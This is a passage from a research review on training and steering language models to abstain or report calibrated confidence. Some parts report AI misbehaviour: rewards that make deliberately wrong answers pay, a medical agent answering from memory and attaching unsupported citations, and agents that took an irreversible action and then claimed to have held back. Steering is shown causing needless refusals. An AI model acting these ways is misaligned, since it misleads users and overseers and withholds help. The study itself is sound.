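| HotpotQA: binary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets: untrained | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six other datasets: binary | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets: RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR made stated confidence far more useful with almost no loss of accuracy, but on datasets other than HotpotQA, that confidence was still off by an average of 21 percentage points. Part of the improvement in distinguishing correct from incorrect answers came from stating something the model already represented. On HotpotQA, the probability the binary-trained model assigned to the words of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. On the other datasets, the AUROC of that probability was lower, at 0.60.

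When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics, RLCR and a separate classifier both had a calibration error of 0.10, but the classifier's AUROC was 0.78 and RLCR's was 0.67. Because the RLCR model always answers, a product that doesn't show users the model's confidence would give them just as many wrong answers as before.

### When a wrong answer costs nothing

Under the Brier score alone, a wrong answer given with zero confidence loses nothing, which is the best result possible. A model can guarantee it by answering every question wrongly on purpose. RLCR's extra point for correctness removes that incentive, but only if the calibration penalty isn't too large. With a penalty *k* times as large, an honest attempt earns

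$$p-kp(1-p)$$

For *k* = 2 this is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when the chance of being right is below 50%. In that case, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence gets a higher expected reward than a real attempt.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models exploit this. They trained Qwen2.5 3B with different rewards and measured its accuracy on easy and hard questions. HotpotQA-Modified removes two source passages at random, which can leave the model without the facts it needs.

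| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32% | 42% | 63% | 21% |
| Brier score or log loss only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and log loss | 27% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 32% | 0% | 53% | 10% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 31% | 40% | 63% | 20% |

Log loss, another standard penalty for misplaced confidence, has no upper limit. When Tan and colleagues combined it with a correctness point, a model that reported its confidence honestly had to be about 65% likely to be right before it could expect a positive reward for answering. As the theory predicts, log loss did more damage than the double Brier penalty on HotpotQA-Modified, and both hurt accuracy most on the hard questions. A much smaller log loss penalty did no visible harm.

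The damage depended heavily on the data. Both faulty combinations wiped out accuracy on DeepMath, even on easy questions, but had little effect on accuracy on BigMath or the original HotpotQA. Tan and colleagues don't yet know why. A developer who tested such a reward only on BigMath could easily have judged it safe.

Some of the lost answers had become abstentions, such as "Unknown" with zero confidence, which a user may prefer on a question the model has a 20% chance of getting right. But abstaining is hard to justify on easy DeepMath questions, where the model trained for correctness alone got 53% right and these two got almost none. Another reward in the study, a Brier-log hybrid, gives models no incentive to fail, yet the model trained with it still got only 33% of those easy questions right.

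### Right answers with unsupported explanations

A reward can only improve what it measures, which matters when the model must also justify its answer. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to search medical guidelines, drug databases and research abstracts, then give an answer with a cited summary of the evidence. They first used supervised fine-tuning on well-supported examples, then reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer.

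Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no citation, or with one that didn't support them, nearly doubled from 16.5% to 31.8%. The summaries also covered less of the evidence that physicians considered important. Chen, Zhang and Cai are concerned about cases such as a model recommending the right heart drug but giving its reduction in events as 38% when the trial found 14%.

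A composite quality score hid the problem. It averages five ratings out of 5, where a higher "overclaiming" rating means less overclaiming:

| | Before | After answer-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3.78 | 4.38 |
| Relevance | 3.55 | 3.85 |
| Consistency | 3.42 | 4.20 |
| Factual support | 3.25 | 2.82 |
| Overclaiming | 3.10 | 3.00 |
| Average | 3.42 | 3.65 |

The model appears to have learned to answer from memory and attach citations afterwards. When the researchers replaced its search results with irrelevant text, its accuracy fell by only 5 points, compared with 17 points for a model trained to use its evidence.

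That second model, the final version of MedAgent-R1, gets no credit for a correct answer unless a separate checking model finds that every claim in the summary follows from its own citations. Smaller reward terms encourage well-supported claims and relevant searches and discourage excessive searching. Unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%, so better support did not require giving up correct answers. Making the credit conditional was important, because when training still rewarded support but also gave credit for unsupported correct answers, 12.8% of claims were unsupported.

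### Fewer false claims, shorter answers

To check long answers without citations, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's whole response with retrieved web pages. Its Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward is 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. Unlike the ordinary binary reward, this one gives "I don't know" a 1. Only the KL penalty discourages the model from abstaining on every question.

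For Qwen3 8B, the share of false claims in open-ended text fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, a relative reduction of 39.3%. On short questions, the model abstained far more often and lost few correct answers:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about entities): before | 20% | 71.2% | 8% |
| PopQA: after | 18% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science): before | 49% | 50.0% | 1% |
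| GPQA: after | 44% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

The rounded figures follow from the published error rates and accuracy on attempted questions. The paper's abstract describes these results as 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong answers, but those are percentage points. The relative reductions are 62% and 43%. When Chen, Asai and colleagues told the trained model to answer every question, its accuracy was as high as before training, so the model had not lost the facts it left out when it could abstain.

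Open-ended answers became shorter. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model had mostly cut false claims, although its hallucination rate on biographies was still 46%. Its answers were also shorter on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model judges the quality of chat replies, but they scored almost the same (53.9, down from 54.7). With a weaker KL penalty, the model learned to avoid errors by writing very short, uninformative replies.

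Scores for mathematics and code held steady or rose slightly. Instruction following fell by only two points on IFEval, which checks whether replies obey explicit instructions. The researchers planned to stop training if any general skill fell by more than 10%, so these results show that developers can preserve these skills while monitoring them, but not that the reward alone would preserve them.

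A continuous reward, VeriScore, did more harm than the binary reward. It scores a reply by the share of its claims that the retrieved pages support. Training with it cut false claims in open-ended text to 40.6%, nearly as low as the binary reward did, but the AlpacaEval score fell to 42.2. A model can raise its share of supported claims by adding irrelevant facts or making vaguer claims, and the trained model's replies did become vaguer. Under the binary reward, extra true statements can't make up for a false one.

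### Naming what is missing

An abstention is more useful if it tells the user what the model would need in order to answer. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, give the example of a mathematics problem that asks for *x*² + *y* but never defines *y*. Their reward, which trained the model that Thakur and colleagues later tested on DeclineCraft, depends on whether the question is answerable:

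| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable | – | 0 | 0.3, or 1 if the model also names what is missing |

A small checking model compares the explanation with a reference during training, and the stronger o4-mini judges it in the final test. Every reply can also earn a point for correct formatting. The results on Liang and colleagues' own test were:

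| | Answerable: right | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: named what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Trained without the −1 penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

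Abstain-R1 improved greatly on the original model, though putting five examples in the prompt achieved much of the same gain in abstention. Abstain-R1 also got more answerable questions right than the original. But the model trained without unanswerable questions, which is a fairer comparison, beat it by 10 points on answerable ones. Comparing Abstain-R1 only with the original model would miss this substantial loss from learning to abstain.

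The reward also teaches Abstain-R1 to abstain only when a question is unanswerable. On an answerable question, a wrong answer scores 0 and "I don't know" scores −1, so a model that recognizes the question as answerable but doesn't know the answer does best by guessing. The same training that teaches the model to notice that *y* is undefined therefore also encourages it to make up a real person's birthday.

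## Whether learned abstention transfers to new kinds of question

Other fixes may have gaps like Abstain-R1's, because developers train on a few kinds of question and users ask many others. Learned abstention can transfer far, in one case from a single arithmetic problem to graduate-level physics. But most tests of transfer check only whether a model can detect defective questions. The few that check whether it can distinguish facts it can recall from those it can't give weaker results.

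### Six reasons to abstain

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. A model passes if it asks for the weight, points out the gap or says it can't answer. The questions fall into six groups, and each requires a model to notice something different:

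| Kind of question | Why a direct answer is wrong | What a model needs in order to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | Nobody has established the answer | A sense of what people have found out |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | The relevant fact |
| Stale | The answer has changed since training | The date its knowledge ends, and which facts change |
| Subjective | The answer depends on a point of view | Awareness that people disagree |
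| Underspecified context | The supplied facts leave out something essential | An attempt to work out the answer |
| Underspecified intent | The question has several readings | The other readings |

A model can therefore do well on one kind of question and badly on another. Questions about aliens or the distant future often sound unanswerable, so a model can learn to abstain on them from the wording alone. That doesn't help with the question about the dog, which sounds ordinary until someone tries to calculate the dose and finds that information is missing.

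Kirichenko and colleagues measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from near-perfect on a dataset called Known Unknowns to near zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. None of the models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, did best on every dataset. Llama 3.1's average recall was about the same with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

Training can also improve one kind of abstention while worsening another. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the versions of Tülu 3, a chatbot built on Llama 3.1, that its developers released after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on examples and then on pairs of better and worse replies raised recall for most kinds of question, but recall on questions with missing context dropped sharply after the first stage. They suspect that the training data contained few questions of this kind.

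Training for step-by-step reasoning weakened abstention more broadly. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary chatbots they were built from. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects the training was meant to improve. The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning, then made up the missing information and gave a definite answer. Giving one of them, s1.1, more room to reason raised its accuracy, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another.

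A prompt describing when to abstain made models abstain more often when they should, without significantly increasing needless abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that prompting can fix what they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty. Later experiments suggest a less pessimistic explanation, at least for questions with missing information: models often detect the gap but have learned to answer anyway.

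### The hallucination tax

Reasoning training usually consists of problems that have answers, so a model never earns a reward for declining to answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how this affects abstention. They trained four small models by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and told them in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. After training, the models rarely abstained on unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, for example, abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterward.

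As a remedy, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to write these by deleting a condition, making it vague or contradicting it. For example, it changed a problem about all the 1,000-element subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2,015 to mention only a set of "some positive integers". Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 87% of the changes correct. The reward was one point for a right answer to an answerable problem or for "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and zero for anything else.

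The table compares ordinary training with training that included the unanswerable problems:

| | Abstained, unanswerable math | Abstained, unanswerable factual questions | Change in accuracy on five answerable math sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 0 to −8 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 0 to −7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | +2 to −4 points |
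| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0 to −10 points |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model barely changed on mathematics. It learned to abstain only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. With larger shares, the other models lost more accuracy on answerable problems. At 50%, Qwen2.5 7B's average accuracy on answerable mathematics fell from about 55% to 45%.

The jump from 1% to 94% on factual questions, after training only on mathematics, is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears. The factual questions came from the unanswerable part of SelfAware, which includes questions such as where all aliens are located, so a model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. All of the answerable test questions were mathematics, so the study didn't test whether the models also began to decline factual questions they could have answered. R-Tuning's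 heavy losses on general trivia show that this is a real risk.

Shi and colleagues conclude that their models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge, but the reward did not encourage this. On an answerable problem, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both scored zero, so guessing could raise the score but never lower it. The training rewarded models for recognizing defective problems, but not for recognizing problems they were likely to get wrong.

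### Training on one payphone problem

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, used a single problem to teach models to abstain. In the problem, the price of a payphone call drops to $0.20 a minute after 16 minutes, and the question is how much a 36-minute call costs. The price for the first 16 minutes isn't given.

The method needs no reference answer and no label marking the problem as unanswerable. It uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed and receives a short instruction to answer if the given information is sufficient and otherwise abstain. The other copy, the student, gets the problem without the instruction and writes 32 attempts. At each word of an attempt, the method compares the student's prediction of the next word with the teacher's and adjusts the student to reduce the difference:

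$$\text{loss}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\|\;\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\big)$$

*x* is the problem, *c* is the instruction, *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the attempt so far and *T* is its length. *D*_KL measures how far apart the student's and teacher's predictions are. They differ most where the student starts to invent a price and the teacher is more likely to stop and abstain, so training has most effect there. Dividing by *T* prevents very long attempts from dominating.

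Li and Gu made ten such updates to each of three Qwen3 models, then tested them without the instruction on 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable questions. The results for Qwen3 4B were:

| | Answerable: right | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 90.6% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Untrained, with the instruction | 90.3% | 0.6% | 74.8% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 90.0% | 0.9% | 76.7% |
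| Trained on 672 unanswerable problems | 89.1% | 1.2% | 83.4% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 87.1% | 3.2% | 86.1% |

Training on the payphone problem alone produced the most abstention on unanswerable questions, but also the most needless abstention, which could account for nearly all of the lost right answers. It scored 2.7 points higher on unanswerable questions than training on 672 unanswerable problems did, and 2 points lower on answerable ones. That is close to a tie, which is still remarkable for a single example. Qwen3 8B improved by a similar amount, but Qwen3 1.7B abstained on fewer unanswerable questions after training (64%) than it did with the instruction alone (70%).

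Abstention also rose on history questions and on GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions. On GPQA, Qwen3 4B's abstention rate on unanswerable questions nearly tripled to 72.5%, although there were only 40 such questions. One of them gives four formulas and asks for "its" oscillation frequency without naming a physical system. The untrained model assumed the question was about magnetic resonance and picked a formula, while the trained model replied that the question didn't identify the system.

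### What the single example teaches

Li and Gu changed the training example to find out which part of it mattered. Restoring the sentence that gave the initial price made the problem answerable, and abstention on unanswerable questions stayed at 46%, about the same as without training, so the missing price was essential. Training on two other answerable problems gave abstention rates of 50% and 61%.

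The arithmetic wasn't needed to raise abstention. Five short questions without numbers, including one that asks what an unspecified policy requires in an unnamed case, raised it to 77% on average. Even a request to answer "a general question", with no question attached, raised it to 76%.

Li and Gu ranked the problems from the unanswerable set by how much the student and teacher disagreed at the start, and the two with the least disagreement had almost no effect. One is to find the largest angle in a triangle where one angle is twice the smallest and another is three times the smallest. The dataset labels this problem unanswerable, but the angles must be 30, 60 and 90 degrees. The teacher had no good reason to abstain, so the wrong label had little effect, whereas ordinary training on examples would have taught the student to abstain.

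The training mostly changed what the model did after pointing out a problem with a question. In its reasoning, untrained Qwen3 4B pointed out a problem with 316 of the 404 unanswerable questions, then gave an unsupported answer to 135 of them (43%). In one case, it noted that a question about the cost of physical therapy didn't give the number or length of the sessions, then assumed one hour a week and answered $750. After training, the model pointed out a problem with 356 questions and gave an unsupported answer to 16 of them (4.5%).

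Li and Gu support this account with a separate classifier, which they trained on the untrained model's activations to tell answerable from unanswerable problems. It worked equally well on the trained model, with an average AUROC of 0.96 on both. The model could already represent that information was missing, as earlier work on the commit-abstain circuit would suggest, and training taught it to act on this.

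If so, the method can help only where a model already has a signal to use. Li and Gu acknowledge that it won't correct a false memory if neither the teacher nor the model's activations show any uncertainty. They also found that longer training made models abstain needlessly on difficult GPQA questions, because a question the model lacks the knowledge to answer can resemble one that is missing information.

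### Two different skills

The payphone problem and a question about a stranger's birthday call for different skills. Any careful reader can see that the payphone problem is missing a price. The birthday question is complete, and whether a model should answer it depends on what that model learned in training, so one model may be right to answer and another right to abstain.

Most tests measure the skill of noticing missing information, or the related skill of recognizing that nobody could answer. Fewer measure whether a model knows which facts it remembers:

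| Test | Noticing a defective or unanswerable question | Knowing whether it remembers a fact |
|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench | Yes | Very little |
| Shi and colleagues' math and SelfAware tests | Yes | No |
| Li and Gu's test | Yes | Only indirectly, through abstention on answerable questions |
| SimpleQA | No | Yes |
| Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA with retrieved passages | Partly | Partly |

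None of AbstentionBench's six groups consists of ordinary questions that have answers the model doesn't know. Its stale questions come closest, since they depend on when a model's knowledge ends. High scores are valuable to people who ask the kinds of question the benchmark tests, but they don't show that the model will stop inventing facts such as birthdays.

Mathematics complicates the distinction, because a model can understand a complete problem and still be unable to solve it. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a classifier used a model's internal states while the model worked on a problem to predict whether its final answer would be right. A classifier trained on grade-school problems also worked well on olympiad problems, and transfer in the other direction was nearly as good. This suggests a general signal for likely failure, but the evidence covers only mathematics.

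### From mathematics to remembered facts

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* offers a more direct test. After its models failed to respond to a threshold stated in the prompt, the researchers trained Qwen3 4B to state a confidence with each answer, using a reward equivalent to RLCR's. The training problems were all mathematics. They then tested the model on difficult mathematics and on SimpleQA, whose short factual questions depend on memory:

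| | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: untrained | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Mathematics: trained | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| SimpleQA: untrained | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| SimpleQA: trained | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.46 |

Some of the skill transferred. On SimpleQA, the untrained model's confidence barely separated right from wrong answers, and training on mathematics made it substantially more informative. The gain came from the model's better judgment of its own answers, since it knew no more facts than before and lowering every confidence by the same amount would have left the AUROC unchanged.

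The result is still far from reliable. Suppose a product withheld every answer with a stated confidence below 50%. It would then give a right answer or withhold a wrong one on 54% of SimpleQA questions, up from 14% before training. But it would still give wrong answers to at least 40% of the questions. Withholding every answer would be the right decision 94% of the time, because the model so rarely answers correctly.

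The paper also describes the small model's calibration error as comparable to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its figures support this for Gemini (0.45) but less so for Grok (0.31). Calibration error is a poor way to compare models with such different accuracy, because a model that is right 6% of the time could bring its error close to zero by stating 6% confidence in every answer, without learning which answers are right.

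Another version took its confidence from the critic, a network that predicts the reward during training. On SimpleQA, its AUROC was slightly higher (0.73), but its calibration error was much larger (0.67). On the same mathematics test, it had the lowest calibration error of any model (0.06), so a developer who chose between the two versions using only that test would have picked the one that was more overconfident about facts.

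### When the threshold doesn't fit

Transfer can be uneven even between sets of factual questions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, extended TruthRL's reward by penalizing confident errors more heavily and by making abstention worth more on questions that the model usually gets wrong. They trained Llama 3 8B on one dataset at a time and tested it on the others, always giving it five retrieved passages. The scores below are the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that always abstained would score zero:

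| Tested on | Untrained, told to abstain if unsure | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on the tested dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | −9.1 | 9.7 | 14.4 |
| HotpotQA | −11.6 | −1.4 | 5.1 |

A model trained on TriviaQA achieved about 80% of the possible improvement on Natural Questions and about 60% on HotpotQA. But on HotpotQA it still gave more wrong answers than right ones, so it scored below zero, the score for never answering. Models trained on Natural Questions or HotpotQA scored above zero on both of the other datasets.

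Question difficulty may explain the difference. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the model got about 61% of TriviaQA questions right but only 21% of HotpotQA questions. A model trained on easy questions may therefore answer hard ones too readily. Zhang and colleagues report that transfer depends on the pair of datasets, but they don't test this explanation.

*You Only Pass Once* (2026) trained a small classifier on one dataset to answer questions or abstain when the information was insufficient. On a different dataset, the classifier's abstention score still ranked the questions well (AUROC 0.93). Performance fell because the answers got worse and the cutoff for abstaining no longer suited the data. A developer with the same problem could keep the abstention score and set a new cutoff using a few labeled questions from the new subject.

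Transfer can also depend on the training method. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on questions about when things happened. Fine-tuning on examples led the models to abstain correctly more often on questions unrelated to time, though the ability transferred only partly. Reinforcement learning made the models overconfident instead.

### From answering to acting

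Abstention is harder for an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks for a user. A user can ignore a chatbot's answer to a defective question, but an agent may already have acted on a defective request, for example by canceling a flight.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. Each pair has one version that an agent should carry out and another that it should decline or ask about. The two versions differ by a single change to the request, the tools or the environment. In one task, for example, a file's metadata gives its version as 2024 but a registry gives it as 2025. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero.

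Among 17 leading models available by May 2026, scores ranged from 33.0% for GPT-4o to 59.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out but only 59.1% of those they should decline. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at declining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

Success at one version of a task barely predicted success at the other. Within each model, the correlation was slightly negative, averaging −0.10. Newer Claude and Gemini models declined more of the tasks they should decline, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting but worse at declining.

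As with questions, results varied widely with the reason for abstaining. Models passed 67% of pairs in which the problem was a lack of suitable tools, but only 28% of those with conflicting evidence. Some tasks also require a skill that question-answering tests don't measure, such as recognizing that an action needs the user's approval because the stakes are high.

Agents often continued even when they had evidence of the problem. In tasks where the problem emerged only after the agent started work, 74% of the failures to abstain came after a tool had returned the relevant information. Similarly, untrained Qwen3 4B detected that the physical therapy question lacked information but still answered $750.

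Some agents declined too late. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Liu and colleagues found that in 115 cases, 2.6% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent took the critical action and then claimed to have held back. GPT-5.1 did this in about 10% of such runs when the task involved changing something. A test based only on the agent's final message would have counted most of these cases as successful abstentions.

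Models were no more careful when an action would have lasting effects. They correctly declined 58.5% of tasks that involved changing something and 61.8% of those that only asked for information. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer that they should have declined, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

Liu and colleagues tested released models, not models trained to abstain on questions, so their results don't show how well such training would transfer to agents. Running Li and Gu's trained models on Liu and colleagues' tasks would be a more direct test. Those models learned to reconsider before giving a final answer, but an agent has to do so before each action it can't undo.

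## Activation steering

Li and Gu's training on the payphone problem worked because the model already represented that information was missing and only had to act on it. Activation steering tries to make the model act on what it already represents without any training. The developer leaves the weights unchanged and shifts the model's activations as it writes, so the developer can quickly turn the fix off, strengthen it or reverse it. The shift can help a model use knowledge it already has, but it can't add a missing fact. In its basic form, steering also affects every question, including those the model was already handling well.

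### Finding a direction and adding it

Suppose a developer wants a model to abstain more often. The developer runs it on a few hundred unanswerable questions, *U*, and a few hundred answerable ones, *A*, and records the activations at one layer once the model has read each question. Each recording, *h*(*x*), is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which marks a point in a space with that many dimensions. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives a direction:

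$$v=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x\in U}h(x)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A}h(x)$$

When the model answers new questions, the developer adds a multiple of this direction at the same layer:

$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha v$$

A positive α pushes the model toward abstaining and a negative α pushes it toward answering. Averaging cancels most features of individual questions, such as their topics, but keeps whatever distinguishes the two groups, which may include accidental differences, such as length. Researchers therefore check that adding *v* changes the behavior as intended and that adding a random vector of the same magnitude does not.

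The right steering strength depends on the model. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, found that a typical activation had a length of about 8 in Llama 3.1 8B and about 61,000 in Gemma 3 12B. They therefore scaled the steering vector to that length, settling on 65% of it for Llama and 5% for Gemma. Steering too strongly makes a model write garbled text, so they ruled out any setting that garbled more than 10% of replies.

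### Steering toward true answers

An early method of this kind, *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), aimed to make models answer truthfully rather than abstain. It works on attention heads, the components that carry information between words. It uses question-and-answer pairs labeled true or false to find the heads whose activations are related to telling the truth, then shifts those activations in the direction associated with true statements while the model writes.

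Researchers often test steering methods on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions written to elicit common misconceptions. For example, when asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, a model may answer that watermelons grow in your stomach, when in fact the seeds pass through your digestive system. A model that repeats this myth was probably also trained on the correct answer, so a good score on TruthfulQA doesn't show that steering helps when the model lacks the fact.

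In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested the two situations separately. They asked each of three models (7 to 9 billion parameters) every question six times. If all six answers were right, they counted the fact as known, and if all six were wrong, as unknown. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between.

They then asked the known questions again with different prompts, and the models got between 4% and 14% of them wrong. Llama 3.1 8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox when a prompt told it to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Other prompts imitated ordinary requests for help, adopted a persona, or described a weak student who only needed to pass a test.

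To correct these errors, Simhi and colleagues steered the 48 attention heads that best separated right answers from wrong ones, much as *Inference-Time Intervention* does. They built one direction from errors on known facts and another from errors on unknown facts. With the prompts that imitated ordinary use, the results were:

| | Known facts: errors corrected | Unknown facts: errors corrected | Right answers lost |
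|---|---|---|---|
| **TriviaQA** | | | |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.2% | 4.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.8% | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.5% | 6.3% | 2.6% |
| **Natural Questions** | | | |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.4% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0% | 5.4% | 6.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.2% | 5.3% | 4.1% |

(The last column is for the direction built from errors on known facts.)

Across all the prompts, steering corrected 7–23% of errors on known facts and 2–7% of errors on unknown ones. The lower rate on unknown facts is expected, because steering uses the same direction for every question and so can't supply the missing answers. The few successes there probably came from lucky guesses and from knowledge that the model had failed to produce in six attempts.

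The small percentages in the last column represent many answers, because the models got far more known questions right than wrong. With the same prompts, Llama got about 106 of every 1,000 known items in Natural Questions wrong. Correcting 19% of those would gain about 20 right answers, but losing 6.7% of the other 894 would turn about 60 right answers wrong. The same calculation gives a net loss for all three models on both datasets, though Gemma would lose only about three answers per 1,000 on TriviaQA. The calculation leaves out unknown questions, where steering might gain some answers.

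In a small trial with Llama, steering harder corrected more errors but also lost more right answers. Doubling the steering strength, α, raised the share of errors corrected on known facts from 13% to 29% and the share of right answers lost from 2% to 10%. Steering the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to, left no right answers.

### A direction for abstaining

Steering can't supply missing facts, but a developer might use it to make the model respond that it lacks them. One difficulty is that questions are unanswerable for different reasons, so Lim and colleagues extracted directions from three datasets: SQuAD 2.0, where the passage lacks the answer; UMWP, which contains unsolvable math problems; and FalseQA, whose questions rest on false premises. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B.

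The three directions partly agreed. Their cosine similarities, which would be 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.24 to 0.57. Lim and colleagues combined them by finding the direction that overlaps most with all three:

$$v_{\text{abs}}=\underset{\lVert v\rVert=1}{\arg\max}\;\sum_{k=1}^{3}(\hat d_k\cdot v)^2$$

Here *d̂*ₖ is the direction from dataset *k*, scaled to length 1. This shared direction accounted for 55–67% of the total overlap, compared with the 33% expected if the three directions had been unrelated. It was almost identical to their plain average.

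Adding it had a dramatic effect. On answerable questions from the three datasets, which the models had all answered before, they now abstained 78–100% of the time. A random push of the same size produced at most 12% abstention. The direction also worked on kinds of question that had played no part in building it:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abstention appropriate** | | | |
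| Subjective questions | 20% → 94% | 24% → 92% | 24% → 98% |
| Ambiguous questions | 14% → 92% | 4% → 92% | 0% → 88% |
| Recent or fast-changing facts | 44% → 96% | 16% → 94% | 2% → 96% |
| **Abstention inappropriate** | | | |
| Trivia questions with answers | 0% → 88% | 0% → 91% | 0% → 93% |
| Small talk | 14% → 90% | 8% → 64% | 8% → 86% |

(The trivia figures start at zero because Lim and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered.)

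The last two rows show that the models also abstained when they had no reason to, so the first three rows are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear. Before steering, Llama answered "Hey man, what's up?" with "Not much, just here to help". After steering, it replied that there was no prior conversation or context. Qwen's 64% on small talk is lower partly because 13 of its 50 replies were garbled.

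### Why this isn't better judgment

The commit-abstain margin described earlier, which measures how strongly a model prefers answering to abstaining, helps explain these results. Suppose, as a simplification, that the margin depends linearly on the activations:

$$\Delta(x)=w\cdot h(x)+b$$

Adding α*v* to the activations changes it to

$$\Delta_{\text{steered}}(x)=\Delta(x)+\alpha\,(w\cdot v)$$

Steering adds a term that doesn't depend on the question, so it lowers the margin by the same amount for "What's up?" as for a question that nobody can answer. Ranked by margin, the questions stay in the same order, so steering raises the model's answering threshold without improving its discrimination.

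Real models aren't linear, so steering could change the order of some questions. But Lim and colleagues' figures fit the simple account fairly well. Before steering, Llama abstained on 44% of questions about recent facts and 14% of small talk, a gap of 30 points. Afterward, it abstained on almost everything, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

Lim and colleagues contributed to this by deliberately choosing a steering strength that would produce nearly as much abstention as possible. With a lower strength, the model might have still answered more of the answerable questions. Testing this would require applying different strengths to a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, then comparing how many of each the model declined. Lim and colleagues were studying whether one direction controls abstention across tasks, and they acknowledge that the abstentions it produces may not be warranted.

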